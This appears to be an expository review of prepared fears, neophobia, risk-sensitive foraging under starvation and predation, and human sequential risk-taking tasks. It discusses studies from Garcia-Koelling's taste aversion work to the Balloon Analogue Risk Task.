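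Uneventful exposure to an object usually makes it more familiar, shows that it is harmless and reduces uncertainty at the same time. Showing an animal an object behind glass every day would make the object familiar without revealing whether it was safe to touch. If the animal then approached the object readily, familiarity alone would be enough to reduce neophobia. If the animal still held back, its remaining caution would have to come from expected danger or uncertainty.

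The existing evidence fits better with the view that neophobic animals follow a rule of treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. They can therefore behave as if they had a negative uncertainty bonus without disliking uncertainty itself.

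## Prepared fears of particular dangers

A neophobic animal hesitates over anything unfamiliar, but many fears are narrower. Someone can be terrified of snakes but relaxed about new foods and places. An animal shows an innate fear the first time it meets the danger, whereas a prepared fear must be learned, but takes less experience to learn than a fear of other things.

Suppose an animal has never seen a snake or a flower. If it is only generally cautious, it should hesitate equally over both. If it has an innate fear of snakes, it should fear the snake immediately. If it is prepared to learn that fear, it should fear the snake only after a bad experience, and the same experience with a flower should produce less fear.

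### Taste and illness

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that what a rat learns to avoid depends on how it was harmed. They gave thirsty rats sweet water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. X-rays or a toxin then made some rats ill, while others received electric shocks. Afterwards, the researchers tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but not "bright, noisy water", and the shocked rats did the opposite.

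The shocked rats did not learn to avoid the taste, which suggests that tastes were not simply easier to notice than lights and noises. Several journals rejected the paper, so Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* points out that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later work supplied. For example, illness might make a rat wary of any strong taste, even one it had not tasted before falling ill. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a comparison group that experiences the taste and the illness far apart in time.

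Taste aversions also form unusually fast. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt*, a single experience can be enough. Rats needed repeated experience to connect taste with shock or lights with nausea, and those associations did not last as well.

A built-in expectation about causes would explain this speed. Suppose a rat falls ill after encountering one new food and nine new sights and sounds. If it considered all ten equally likely to be the cause, it would give the food a 10% chance. If it considered a taste 50 times as likely as any one sight or sound, that chance would rise to 85%. It could then stop eating that food after one illness and continue to explore everything else.

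But a taste aversion protects only an animal that survives the first dose. The toxins in the Californian mushrooms usually cause no symptoms for at least six hours, by which time the eater may have absorbed a fatal amount.

### Monkeys and edited films

Martin Seligman applied the idea of prepared learning to human phobias in 1971. He proposed that people inherit a readiness to fear things that threatened their ancestors, because ancestors who learned such fears quickly were more likely to survive. In his theory, as summarised in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, prepared fears form faster and fade more slowly than other fears, and they resist reasoning.

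The theory is hard to test in people because they have usually heard frightening things about snakes before they enter a laboratory. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) avoided this problem by using laboratory-reared monkeys that had no experience of snakes or flowers.

They filmed two other monkeys, the models, reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the films to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers, so the models' behaviour was identical in both versions.

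Twenty-two monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session included 12 minutes of fearful behaviour, along with short clips in which the models calmly reached over wooden blocks. Before and after the training, the researchers timed how long each monkey took to reach over an object for a treat. They also recorded 12 signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

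At first, both groups reached quickly over everything. After the films, the snake group took much longer to reach over toy snakes than over blocks and showed more distress. The flower group still reached quickly over flowers. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched models react to a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit and learned to fear only the crocodile.

These results fit prepared learning better than innate fear or general caution, because the monkeys were calm around toy snakes until they saw another monkey react with fear. Mineka and Cook found that monkeys became afraid of snakes after only one session of watching a frightened monkey. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, so the flowers were not too dull to learn about.

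But the experiments were small, so they can't rule out a weak fear of flowers. The models had also actually been reacting to snakes, so their movements may have looked less convincing beside a flower or a rabbit.

### Do people's fears of snakes last longer?

Arne Öhman and his colleagues began testing Seligman's theory in people in the 1970s. In a typical experiment, participants see pictures followed by mild electric shocks, then see the same pictures without shocks. The researchers measure sweating through changes in the skin's electrical conductance. If the theory is right, the response to snakes and spiders should fade more slowly than the response to flowers and mushrooms. (Mushrooms served as a harmless comparison, although some species are deadly.)

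Building on such results, Öhman and Mineka (2001) proposed a broader theory in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*: the brain has an evolved fear system that responds automatically to dangers our ancestors faced and is hard to control by thinking. In one supporting experiment, cited in *The what and where of the threat superiority effect in children's memory* (2026), another image masked each picture, yet people still developed a sweating response to pictures of snakes and spiders, though not to those of flowers and mushrooms.

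In 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments on whether fears of snakes and spiders fade more slowly than other fears, and found that only 10 supported the claim. They concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias, and suggested that journals' preference for positive results could account for the early supportive findings.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objects that counting successful experiments is misleading when most experiments are too small to detect the effect. After some corrections, he found 11 statistically significant results among 26 tests. He estimates that preparedness explains about 3.5% of the variation in responses, or 1.2% without the experiments by Öhman's group. An experiment would need roughly 100 to 230 participants to detect the smaller effect reliably, but the median experiment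 had 54.

With 54 participants, a test has a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If all 26 tests had used 54 participants, about 7 to 14 should have succeeded. With no effect, only one or two should have succeeded by chance. The 11 successes therefore look more like a weak effect than none, although unpublished failures would lower the true success rate. Del Giudice also examined how far the p-values of the significant results fell below the usual threshold, and concluded that selective reporting alone could not explain these results.

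He accepts that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias and calls for large experiments with preregistered analyses. The monkey experiments tested how easily a fear forms rather than how long it lasts, so they do not provide the missing evidence.

### Do infants fear snakes or only notice them?

If people have an innate fear of snakes, infants might show it before anyone could teach it to them. *Developmental differences in infants' attention* reports that infants aged 4 to 24 months looked first at snakes more often than at frogs, and that this tendency did not change with age.

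Noticing something is different from fearing it, though. Vanessa LoBue and her colleagues let children aged 11 months to 3 years play in a room with toys and live animals. The children showed more interest in the animals than in the toys, even when the animals included a snake and a tarantula (UPI, 2012). But both the children and their parents were careful around these two animals, according to the Norwegian journal Psykologtidsskriftet.

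LoBue and Cat Thrasher also showed infants aged 6 to 9 months videos of snakes and elephants, accompanied by a frightened or happy voice. They startled the infants during the videos and measured how strongly the infants blinked. The infants blinked less strongly during the snake videos, especially with the frightened voice, whereas people normally blink harder when startled while watching something unpleasant.

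Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, consider that result hard to interpret, partly because the videos differed in colour and brightness. They instead measured the pupils of 6-month-olds looking at pictures matched for both. Pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 for flowers, and by 0.16 for both snakes and fish.

The infants had seen snakes and fish mixed together, so their reaction to one might have carried over to the other. When the researchers showed snakes to one group of 16 infants and fish to another, the average reactions were 0.29 and 0.17 millimetres. Hoehl and colleagues see this as support for an evolved sensitivity to snakes and spiders. In a commentary on their paper, Denzer (2018) disputes this conclusion, arguing that they gave no evidence for how these animals had threatened early humans.

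Pupils widen with arousal, which can come from interest as well as fear. The results fit an inherited tendency to pay attention to snakes, which could make a later fear easier to learn. *The influence of anthropomorphism on children's learning and attitudes toward snakes* (2024) argues that most children then acquire the fear from what they hear. In its experiment, 89 children aged about 4 to 6 reported less fear of snakes after listening to a factual story about one. But the experiment had no group without a story, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

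### Snakes, guns and cars

If evolution prepared people for ancestral dangers, they might react less to modern ones. Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, tested this with 119 adults in central Europe. Each person saw 28 pictures of one kind of threat, mixed with 28 pictures of leaves, while sensors on two fingers measured sweating.

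| Pictures | Chance of a skin response | Average fear rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42% | 2.8 |
| Venomous snakes | 20% | 3.4 |
| Firearms | 19% | 3.2 |
| Airborne disease | 16% | 2.6 |
| Leaves | 12% | Not rated |

Heights stood out, but snakes and firearms did not clearly differ. Response strength slightly favored ancestral threats, since only heights and snakes produced stronger responses than leaves did. The experiment measured adults' existing reactions, not how easily they had learned them, so it is a better test of whether ancestral threats are special today than of how fears begin.

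Snakes now kill about five people a year in the United States, while road crashes kill roughly 40,000. Yet Cook and Mineka note that fears of snakes are fairly common, unlike fears of electrical outlets. People do fear modern dangers, though. In *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats*, Peléšková, Polák and colleagues (2024) asked 660 people to rate 60 short descriptions of threats. Average fear was 4.8 out of 7 for the modern dangers and 4.3 for the ancestral ones, with electricity and car accidents among the most frightening. A follow-up, *Imprint of ancestral and modern threats in human mind*, also found that modern dangers caused the most fear.

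People may fear a car accident without fearing a parked car. Most people have also made thousands of safe car journeys, which would weaken a fear of cars, but have rarely been near a snake. This difference in experience could explain much of why snake phobias are more common than car phobias, even if people were equally ready to fear both.

### Predators that prey do not recognise

The limits of inherited fears are clearer in animals that meet new predators. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds within about four decades. These birds had evolved without any similar predator, and their failure to recognise the snake may have contributed to their decline. However, a bird that recognises a snake can still lose its eggs and chicks to it.

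Animals on islands with few predators often lose some of their general wariness. In 2014, William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland compared 66 lizard species and found that island species let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland species did. The difference was greater for islands farther from the mainland.

Experience can restore some of this caution. Thomas Rödl and colleagues reported in 2007 that marine iguanas in the Galápagos with no experience of predators lacked a normal hormonal stress response when people chased them. The response returned with experience, and the iguanas began to flee sooner. But they still let people come so close that they could not have escaped the dogs and cats that settlers had brought to the islands.

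Naive animals may also learn to fear some dangers more readily than others. Andrea Griffin, Christopher Evans and Daniel Blumstein showed tammar wallabies a model fox together with a person who tried to catch them with a net. The wallabies became more wary of the fox and of a model cat, but not of a model goat. They may be predisposed to fear predators, or they may have become wary of the cat only because it looks more like a fox than a goat does.

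### When a narrow fear is worth having

A narrow fear does an animal little harm because it leaves most of the world open to exploration. Suppose an animal meets 100 unfamiliar kinds of thing during its life, of which 10 look like snakes. Avoiding a harmless kind means missing 1 unit of food, and approaching a dangerous kind is as harmful, on average, as missing 50 units. The table shows the total loss from three ways of behaving.

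| Behaviour | Five dangers, four snake-like | Five dangers, one snake-like | No dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach everything | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Avoid only snake-like things | 56 | 209 | 10 |
| Avoid everything unfamiliar | 95 | 95 | 100 |

The narrow fear is best when most dangers look like snakes. It does much worse when only one danger looks like a snake, even though the total number of dangers is the same. In this example, the narrow fear beats general caution only if at least four of the five dangers look like snakes. General caution is the worst choice where nothing is dangerous, which could explain why wariness declines on islands.

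The table treats fears as fixed, but an animal that can learn a new danger from one bad encounter can avoid it afterwards. Prepared learning also means that an animal doesn't have to avoid snake-like things where no snake has ever harmed or frightened any animal. Its weakness is that some animal must have a bad experience first, and the learner benefits only if it survives that experience or watches from a safe distance.

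## Foraging under variable food supply and under predation

A fear of snakes or of unfamiliar food protects an animal from harm, but an animal that avoids every danger may starve. Starvation and predation are both fatal, but they affect choices differently. An animal close to starving may need to gamble, while an animal with plenty of food has good reason to avoid places where predators could catch it.

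### When only a gamble can save the animal

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive a winter night. One feeding place always gives 9 units, and another gives 4 or 14 with equal probability. Both average 9, but a bird that takes the steady food will die, and one that takes the variable food has a 50% chance of surviving. If both places gave 2 units more, the steady food would guarantee survival and the variable food would still give only a 50% chance.

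David Stephens turned this idea into the energy-budget rule in 1981. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. If a bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs R to survive, its chance of surviving is

Φ((μ − R) / σ)

When μ is below R, the fraction is negative, so a larger σ moves it towards zero and raises the chance of survival towards 50%. When μ is above R, a larger σ lowers the chance towards 50%. The bird should therefore prefer variable food if it expects to fall short and steady food if it expects to have enough.

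| Average reserves at dusk (need = 10) | Survival with σ = 1 | Survival with σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 58% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The last row shows why Lim and colleagues propose a gradual version of the rule. A bird with far more food than it needs loses almost nothing by gambling, so natural selection favors caution only weakly.

A second threshold can make a moderate gamble best. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, use this to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night and 16 to survive with enough to breed, and that these outcomes are worth 5 and 7. A steady 13 units is worth 5. An even gamble between 10 and 16 units is worth 6 on average, because the bird survives either way. An even gamble between 6 and 20 is worth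 only 3.5, because the bird dies if it gets 6.

The rule concerns risk, since the bird knows the odds, but similar reasoning applies to a food source it has never tried. Suppose a bird needs 10 units to survive and its usual food gives 9, while its belief about a new source has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. The new source seems worse on average, but it offers a 23% chance of exceeding 10 units, and the usual food offers none. A bird whose usual food gives 11 units should refuse a new source with a mean of 13 and the same standard deviation, because it would have a 23% chance of starving. The hungry bird acts as if it had an uncertainty bonus and the well-fed bird as if it had a penalty, even though neither plans to use what it learns.

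### Hungry juncos

Thomas Caraco and colleagues first tested the idea in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. According to De Petrillo and Rosati (2019), in *Ecological rationality*, the birds preferred a constant number of seeds after one hour without food and a variable number after four hours.

*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports a repeat of the experiment with four birds of a related species. Each bird lived in an aviary at 10°C with 10 hours of light. After its morning feed, it needed about 602 more seeds to keep its weight steady. Caraco varied how long the birds went without food and how quickly they could eat afterwards. In each of the 84 tests, a bird learned about two feeding stations over 24 trials and then chose between them 25 times. One station gave a fixed number of seeds, and the other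 gave one of two amounts that averaged the same number.

| | Enough food | About enough | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without food | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seeds per hour afterwards | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| Seeds available by lights out | 900 | 585 | 270 |
| Tests in which birds preferred steady food | 26 | 11 | 0 |
| Tests in which birds preferred variable food | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Tests with no clear preference | 6 | 16 | 1 |

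The preferences changed in the direction the rule predicts, but the arithmetic does not fully explain them. The larger amount at the variable station was never more than twice the average, so even if a bird with too little food had won every gamble, it could have eaten at most 540 seeds by lights out, still short of 602. A bird with enough food had almost no chance of falling short by gambling.

A junco can survive a night in which it loses some weight, so the true threshold may have been lower than 602 seeds. The birds may also have followed a simpler rule that usually works in nature, such as gambling when hungry. The experiment shows that their preferences depended on their energy supply, but not that they calculated their chances of survival.

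In almost every test, the birds also kept visiting the station they liked less. Caraco suspected that they were checking whether the food had changed, which would be a form of directed exploration. But he could not rule out that they were mixing visits to the two stations to get a preferred amount of variability.

### How well the rule has held up

In 1996, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. Animals were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, but almost always preferred variable delays to fixed ones. In 2013, Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed experiments that had changed animals' energy budgets. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of the 35 showed the predicted switch, and failures became more common over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden suspected that the true success rate was even lower, because journals tend to favour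 positive results. They also objected that early experimenters had assumed the animals knew the odds, when the animals had to learn them.

Their alternative explanation is that an animal remembers large amounts less precisely than small ones. After eating 3 units on some visits and 7 on others, its clearest memory is of 3, so it may prefer a steady 5. But Lim and colleagues point out that the same animal would prefer a steady 5 to an equal chance of 4 or 8, and so would get less food. The explanation also predicts only risk aversion, which just 8 of the 35 experiments found consistently.

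Lim and colleagues defend the energy-budget rule by arguing that many of its failures involved larger animals, which can survive a bad day, or animals too far from starvation for variance to matter. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the rule hard to refute unless experimenters measure how close an animal is to starving. It also doesn't explain why Caraco's juncos had such strong preferences when gambling made so little difference.

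Houston and Rosenström identify another problem, which appears when an animal makes several choices in a row. Suppose a bird feeds three times and needs 30 units in total, with the same choice each time between a steady 9 and a gamble on 4 or 14. Always taking the steady food gives it 27 units, so it dies. Always gambling gives it a 50% chance of survival. Its best plan is to gamble first, then take the steady food twice if it wins or keep gambling if it loses, which raises the chance to 62.5%. Under the rule, a bird therefore never abandons the variable food after a loss. Yet rats, monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after winning and leave it after losing.

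Some recent experiments do support the rule. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, offered Indian lizards a dish that always held two mealworms and another that held either none or four. Lizards tested every day chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards that went 48 hours without food before each day of testing chose the steady dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. Their preference reversed, but much less strongly than the juncos' did. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food when travel between feeding places was short, but had no preference when it was long, which made food harder to get.

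The rule is a sound description of what an animal near starvation should do, but it has correctly predicted what animals actually do too rarely to be a general law.

### Why laboratory macaques gamble

Rhesus macaques' strong preference for gambles was puzzling because they were in no danger of starving. In a 2005 experiment, two monkeys chose between a medium amount of juice and an equal chance of a large or small amount. They preferred the gamble, even when the chance of winning was only one in three and the gamble gave less juice on average.

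In *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) attribute the monkeys' preference for gambling mainly to the design of the experiments. Each choice involved about 1/2,000 of a monkey's daily fluid, which they compare to 6 cents for an American earning $120 a day. The monkeys made hundreds or thousands of choices, a few seconds apart, and learned the odds from experience. When the researchers increased the delay between choices to 90 seconds, the preference for gambling disappeared.

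The monkeys may also have found unpredictability attractive. They strongly preferred an option that gave large and small rewards at random to one that alternated between them. Both options gave the same amounts, so the attraction of large rewards cannot explain this choice. Heilbronner and Hayden suggest that a drive for information contributes to gambling, which would fit macaques' willingness to give up water to learn a result early.

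In *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task* (Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann, 2019), three macaques moved around a cage about 3 metres wide with a juice feeder in each corner. The first press of a feeder's lever gave 2 millilitres, and each further press gave slightly less until the monkey left and the feeder refilled. At two of the feeders, every press randomly gave up to 1 millilitre more or less than this declining amount.

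All three monkeys left the variable feeders sooner than the steady ones, after an average of 8.2 to 9.5 presses compared with 9.1 to 10.7. Two of the same monkeys had chosen the gamble about two-thirds of the time in a standard computer task. But they showed no preference for visiting either type of feeder, so their aversion to variability affected only how long they stayed. When the researchers doubled the basic amount of juice at every feeder but left the variation unchanged, the monkeys tended to stay longer at the variable feeders instead, although the energy-budget rule would not predict more gambling when food is plentiful.

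The computer task and the cage differed in many ways, including reward size and the need to walk, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Small stakes and rapid choices may not be the whole explanation. Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, gave two macaques sweets and cereal instead of juice, with about 15 seconds between choices. The monkeys still chose an even chance of two marshmallows or none over one certain marshmallow more than 80% of the time. They preferred the safe option only when it gave four times as much on average.

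Some researchers explain such preferences by a species' natural diet. Haun, Nawroth and Call (2011), in *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, found that chimpanzees and orangutans gambled more than bonobos and gorillas, and suggested that chimpanzees and orangutans search more persistently for fruit when it is scarce. Houston and Rosenström doubt this reasoning, because an unpredictable environment could equally favour storing food or saving energy. Other researchers have argued that lemurs avoid gambles because Madagascar's environment is unpredictable, so researchers have used the same kind of environment to explain both taking and avoiding gambles.

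### What a forager leaves behind

Variation in food matters less if feeding is dangerous. If every feeding place is equally exposed to predators, the danger does not change which place gives an animal the best chance of avoiding starvation. If one place is more exposed, the animal has to weigh any extra food there against a higher chance of being eaten.

In 1988, Joel Brown proposed a way to measure this trade-off. An experimenter mixes a known quantity of seeds into a tray of sand and leaves it out for a wild animal. The seeds become harder to find as the animal eats them, and eventually it gives up. The amount of food left is called the giving-up density. If the animal leaves more in an exposed tray than in an otherwise identical tray under a bush, the difference indicates how dangerous the exposed place seems to it.

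According to Brown's model, a forager should leave when its harvest rate falls to

H = C + P + M

C is the energy it spends on foraging, P is the cost of predation, and M is the value of whatever it could be doing elsewhere. The three costs need a common unit, so Brown converts danger into food:

P = μF / v

Here μ is the chance per minute that a predator kills the forager, F is the future reproduction the forager would lose by dying, and v is the future reproduction it gains from one more unit of food.

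Suppose a mouse finds 10% of the remaining seeds each minute, and C and M are each worth 1 seed per minute. In the open, a predator has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of killing the mouse. The mouse can expect 10 future offspring, and each extra seed adds 0.005 to that number. P is then 0.001 × 10 / 0.005, or 2 seeds per minute. The mouse leaves when its harvest rate falls to C + M + P, or 4 seeds per minute, which happens when 40 seeds remain.

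| Situation | Predation cost (seeds per minute) | Seeds left |
|---|---|---|
| Under a bush, with no danger | 0 | 20 |
| In the open | 2 | 40 |
| In the open, expecting only 5 future offspring | 1 | 30 |
| In the open and very hungry, so each seed adds 0.02 offspring | 0.5 | 25 |

The last two rows show why giving-up densities need careful interpretation. A mouse that leaves fewer seeds may judge the place just as dangerous but be hungrier or have less to lose. Comparing nearby trays on the same night reduces this problem, because the same animals visit them in roughly the same condition.

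Animals can also reduce danger by changing how they eat. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes laboratory experiments in which rodents get all their food by leaving a safe nest for a place that may be dangerous. When Michael Fanselow and colleagues made unpredictable electric shocks more frequent in the feeding area, rats took fewer but larger meals, so they could eat well while making fewer trips.

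### Elk, wolves and the landscape of fear

John Laundré, Lucina Hernández and Kelly Altendorf popularised the term "landscape of fear" in 2001 to describe how the danger an animal perceives varies from place to place. They studied elk and bison in Yellowstone National Park, where wolves had returned in 1995 after decades of absence, and recorded how much time the animals spent watching their surroundings.

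By the second year, female elk with calves were watchful about 48% of the time in areas with wolves. Females without calves also became more watchful than those in areas without wolves, but males did not and were watchful only about 12% of the time. Laundré and colleagues suggested that such changes in behaviour could affect elk more than the wolves' killing does.

Other researchers extended this idea to plants, arguing that elk avoided dangerous places and so allowed young aspen and willow to recover there. Matthew Kauffman and colleagues tested this in 2010 by fencing elk out of some aspen plots. They found that elk damaged unfenced aspen as much in places where wolves were more likely to kill elk as in safer places. Any recovery of the trees might therefore depend more on the number of elk than on where elk are afraid to eat.

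Danger also varies with time. Michel Kohl and colleagues reported in 2018 that Yellowstone's wolves hunted mainly in the morning and evening, and that elk used dangerous places when the wolves were less active. A map that ignores the time of day would overstate the risk these elk took. An animal that faces danger for one hour a day can wait for it to pass, but one that faces it almost constantly has to eat anyway. Ferrari, Sih and Chivers (2009), in *The paradox of risk allocation*, note that many studies had found that prey watch more and eat less when predators are a greater threat, but few had examined how the timing of danger affects this.

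Researchers also disagree about how much wolves harm elk by frightening them. Scott Creel and colleagues found in 2007 that elk living with more wolves had lower levels of a pregnancy hormone and produced fewer calves. But Arthur Middleton and colleagues reported in 2013 that elk in a nearby herd came within a kilometre of wolves only about once every nine days, and that those with more encounters were no thinner and no less likely to be pregnant. Because wolves also kill elk, it is hard to separate the effects of fear and killing using observations like these.

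### Frightening sounds without predators

In 2011, Liana Zanette and colleagues separated the effect of fearing predators from the effect of being killed by them in an experiment with wild song sparrows. They protected nests from predators with electric fences and netting, then played recordings of either predators or harmless animals nearby throughout the breeding season. Sparrows that heard predators produced 40% fewer offspring in a year. They laid fewer eggs, fewer of the eggs hatched, and more of the chicks died. The frightened parents spent less time sitting on their eggs and brought food less often.

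In a later experiment, Marek Allen, Michael Clinchy and Zanette followed sparrows over three breeding seasons. Parents that heard predator sounds produced 53% fewer young that survived to join the breeding population than parents that heard harmless sounds. They estimated that the population would shrink by 9% a year with predator sounds and grow by 6% a year with harmless ones. After five years, the population exposed to predator sounds would be less than half the size of the other.

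Fear directly reduced foraging in an experiment by Justin Suraci and colleagues. When they played recordings of dogs along Canadian shores for a month, raccoons spent 66% less time foraging there, and the crabs they usually ate became more common.

These experiments show that caution can be very harmful even when nothing attacks the animal, but they do not measure its benefits. The fences had already removed most of the danger, so the sparrows could not save their chicks by being careful. In an ordinary nest, the same behaviour might keep a predator from finding the chicks or catching a parent.

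### Having more to lose

In Brown's formula, the cost of predation rises with F, the future that an animal would lose by dying. Colin Clark developed this idea in 1994 as the asset-protection principle: the more an animal has built up towards future reproduction, the more carefully it should protect what it has. Suppose feeding in the open gains an animal 2 units of future reproduction but carries a 1% chance of death. The trip is worthwhile for a young animal whose future is worth 100 units, because it loses 1 unit on average, but not for an animal whose future is worth 400, which loses 4.

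The watchful elk mothers in Yellowstone fit this principle, because they had calves to protect. But calves are also easier for wolves to kill, so the mothers may have been responding to greater danger. The males may have been less watchful because they were thin after the autumn mating season and needed to eat, which would raise v in Brown's formula.

An animal that needs food should sometimes accept a serious risk of being killed. Suppose again that a bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. If it can find only 9 under cover, it will starve if it stays there, so it should go to an exposed place that gives 12, even with a 30% chance of being killed. If it can find 11 under cover, it should stay.

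Exploration follows the same logic. In the earlier choice between a known reward of 5 and an uncertain option, a longer future raised both the value of information and the cost of dying, but existing assets raise only the cost. A player with 100 later choices could accept up to a 7.1% chance of a fatal first try. If she also had 500 points that she would lose by dying, the limit would fall to

38.6 / (539.6 + 500) = 3.7%

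The information is worth as much to her as before, but she has almost twice as much to lose. An animal should therefore become more selective about dangerous exploration as it builds up assets, even if it has just as long left to live. It has no reason to cut back on safe exploration, such as watching a new feeding place from cover or visiting it when predators are inactive.

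## Human choice when one mistake ends the game

Experimenters can't expose people to starvation or predators, so they use games in which points or money build up until one bad outcome ends the round.

### Pumping up a balloon

Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced the best known of these games, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). Each click inflates a balloon on a screen and adds a fixed sum to a temporary bank. The player can stop at any time and keep the money, but she loses it all if the balloon bursts first. Players typically get 30 balloons.

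Pleskac (2004), in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*, explains that the computer usually picks each balloon's bursting point at random from 1 to 128, without telling the player the range. A plan to stop after k pumps succeeds if the bursting point is higher than k, which has a probability of (128 − k)/128. If each pump earns 1 unit, the plan earns on average

k(128 − k) / 128

The expected payoff peaks at 32 units when k = 64. Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. After k safe pumps, 128 − k possible bursting points remain, including the next pump. Pumping again loses k units in that one case and gains 1 unit in each of the other 127 − k, so it is worthwhile until k reaches 64.

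People stop much earlier. The original experiment used three kinds of balloon, and the table shows what a player would earn by always stopping at the average number of pumps.

| Best number of pumps | Average number of pumps | Share of the best possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28 | 68% |
| 16 | 11 | 90% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 98% |

The shortfall was largest for the balloon least likely to burst on any given pump. Effort and impatience do not seem to be the main reasons, because people in later experiments still stopped early when the balloon inflated by itself and when every round lasted equally long.

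### Learning when to stop

A player who doesn't know the range has to learn from balloons that burst and balloons that don't. Thomas Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez compared several accounts of this learning in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task* (2005). In the account they preferred, which Pleskac sets out in detail, the player believes that every pump is equally likely to burst the balloon. She estimates the chance of surviving a pump as

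q = (a + pumps survived so far) / (m + all pumps so far)

Here a and m describe her initial belief, as if she had already seen m pumps and a of them had been safe. Before each balloon, she sets a target of

−γ / ln(q)

The participant's target is the number of pumps with the highest expected value if x units of money are worth x^γ to her. If γ is below 1, each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before. Her stopping point varies randomly around this target.

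Suppose a = 98, m = 100 and γ = 0.6. Her first target is about 30 pumps. If she makes 30 pumps and the balloon survives, her next target is 39. If it bursts on the 20th pump, her next target is 24.

This model fitted the choices of 58 people better than models in which the player knew that the hazard rises with each pump. In the model, early stopping has to come from initial pessimism or a low γ, because the mistaken belief does not explain it. A player who held that belief, valued money in proportion to its amount and learned from many balloons would settle at about 85 pumps, which is too many.

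The model also gives the player no reason to explore. She updates her beliefs after each balloon but never pumps further just to learn, although an early burst loses her only one balloon and what she learns could help with the other 29.

Pleskac warned that constant-hazard models might fit better only because they are more flexible. *The Scaled Target Learning Model* describes a simpler process, in which people adjust their pumping after wins and losses. It performed as well as or better than three competing models, so good fits do not show that players estimate probabilities. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, instead model caution with conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst *x*% of cases.

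### Cards and hidden intentions

Dijkstra, Tiemeier and colleagues (2020), in *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, gave the Columbia Card Task to 4,538 nine-year-olds. Each round has 32 face-down cards, of which one or three are loss cards. Each of the other cards earns 10 or 30 points. A loss card subtracts 250 or 750 points and ends the round. The screen shows the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, so players don't need to learn the odds and face risk but no ambiguity.

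With one loss card, gains of 30 and a loss of 250, a player who wants the highest average score should turn 23 cards. In half of the eight possible combinations of these values, she should turn none.

In both games, the experimenter wants to know how far a player was willing to go, but a round that ends in a loss shows only that she was willing to go at least that far. Such observations are called censored, and they made up 68% of the children's rounds.

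Suppose a child always intends to turn 16 cards. With one loss card in the deck, she will turn 12.3 on average, because the loss card ends half of her rounds early. With three, she will turn 7.8. She seems to respond to the greater risk even though she still intends to turn 16.

The usual balloon score leaves out the rounds that end in a loss. This creates a different bias, which explains part of the apparent caution in the balloon game. If a player plans 20 pumps for half of her balloons and 60 for the rest, her true average is 40. But more of the balloons with 60 planned pumps burst, so the average among the unburst balloons is about 35.

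One solution is to ask players in advance how many cards they intend to turn, but this removes the excitement of continuing after each success. In the card game, that excitement increased risk taking more in adolescents than in adults. Another solution is to rig the deck so that the loss card usually comes last, but this deceives players. Dijkstra and colleagues instead use a statistical model that treats a loss on the tenth card as evidence that the child intended to turn ten or more.

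### Searching above a red line

In the balloon and card games, the only choice is whether to continue. *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018) also let people choose where to search. In the first experiment, 61 people looked for high rewards among 21 positions on a line, where nearby positions gave similar rewards. Each person played nine rounds of up to ten choices, and each round began with one position whose reward was above a red line. A result below the red line ended the round, so the player kept her earlier points but lost her remaining choices.

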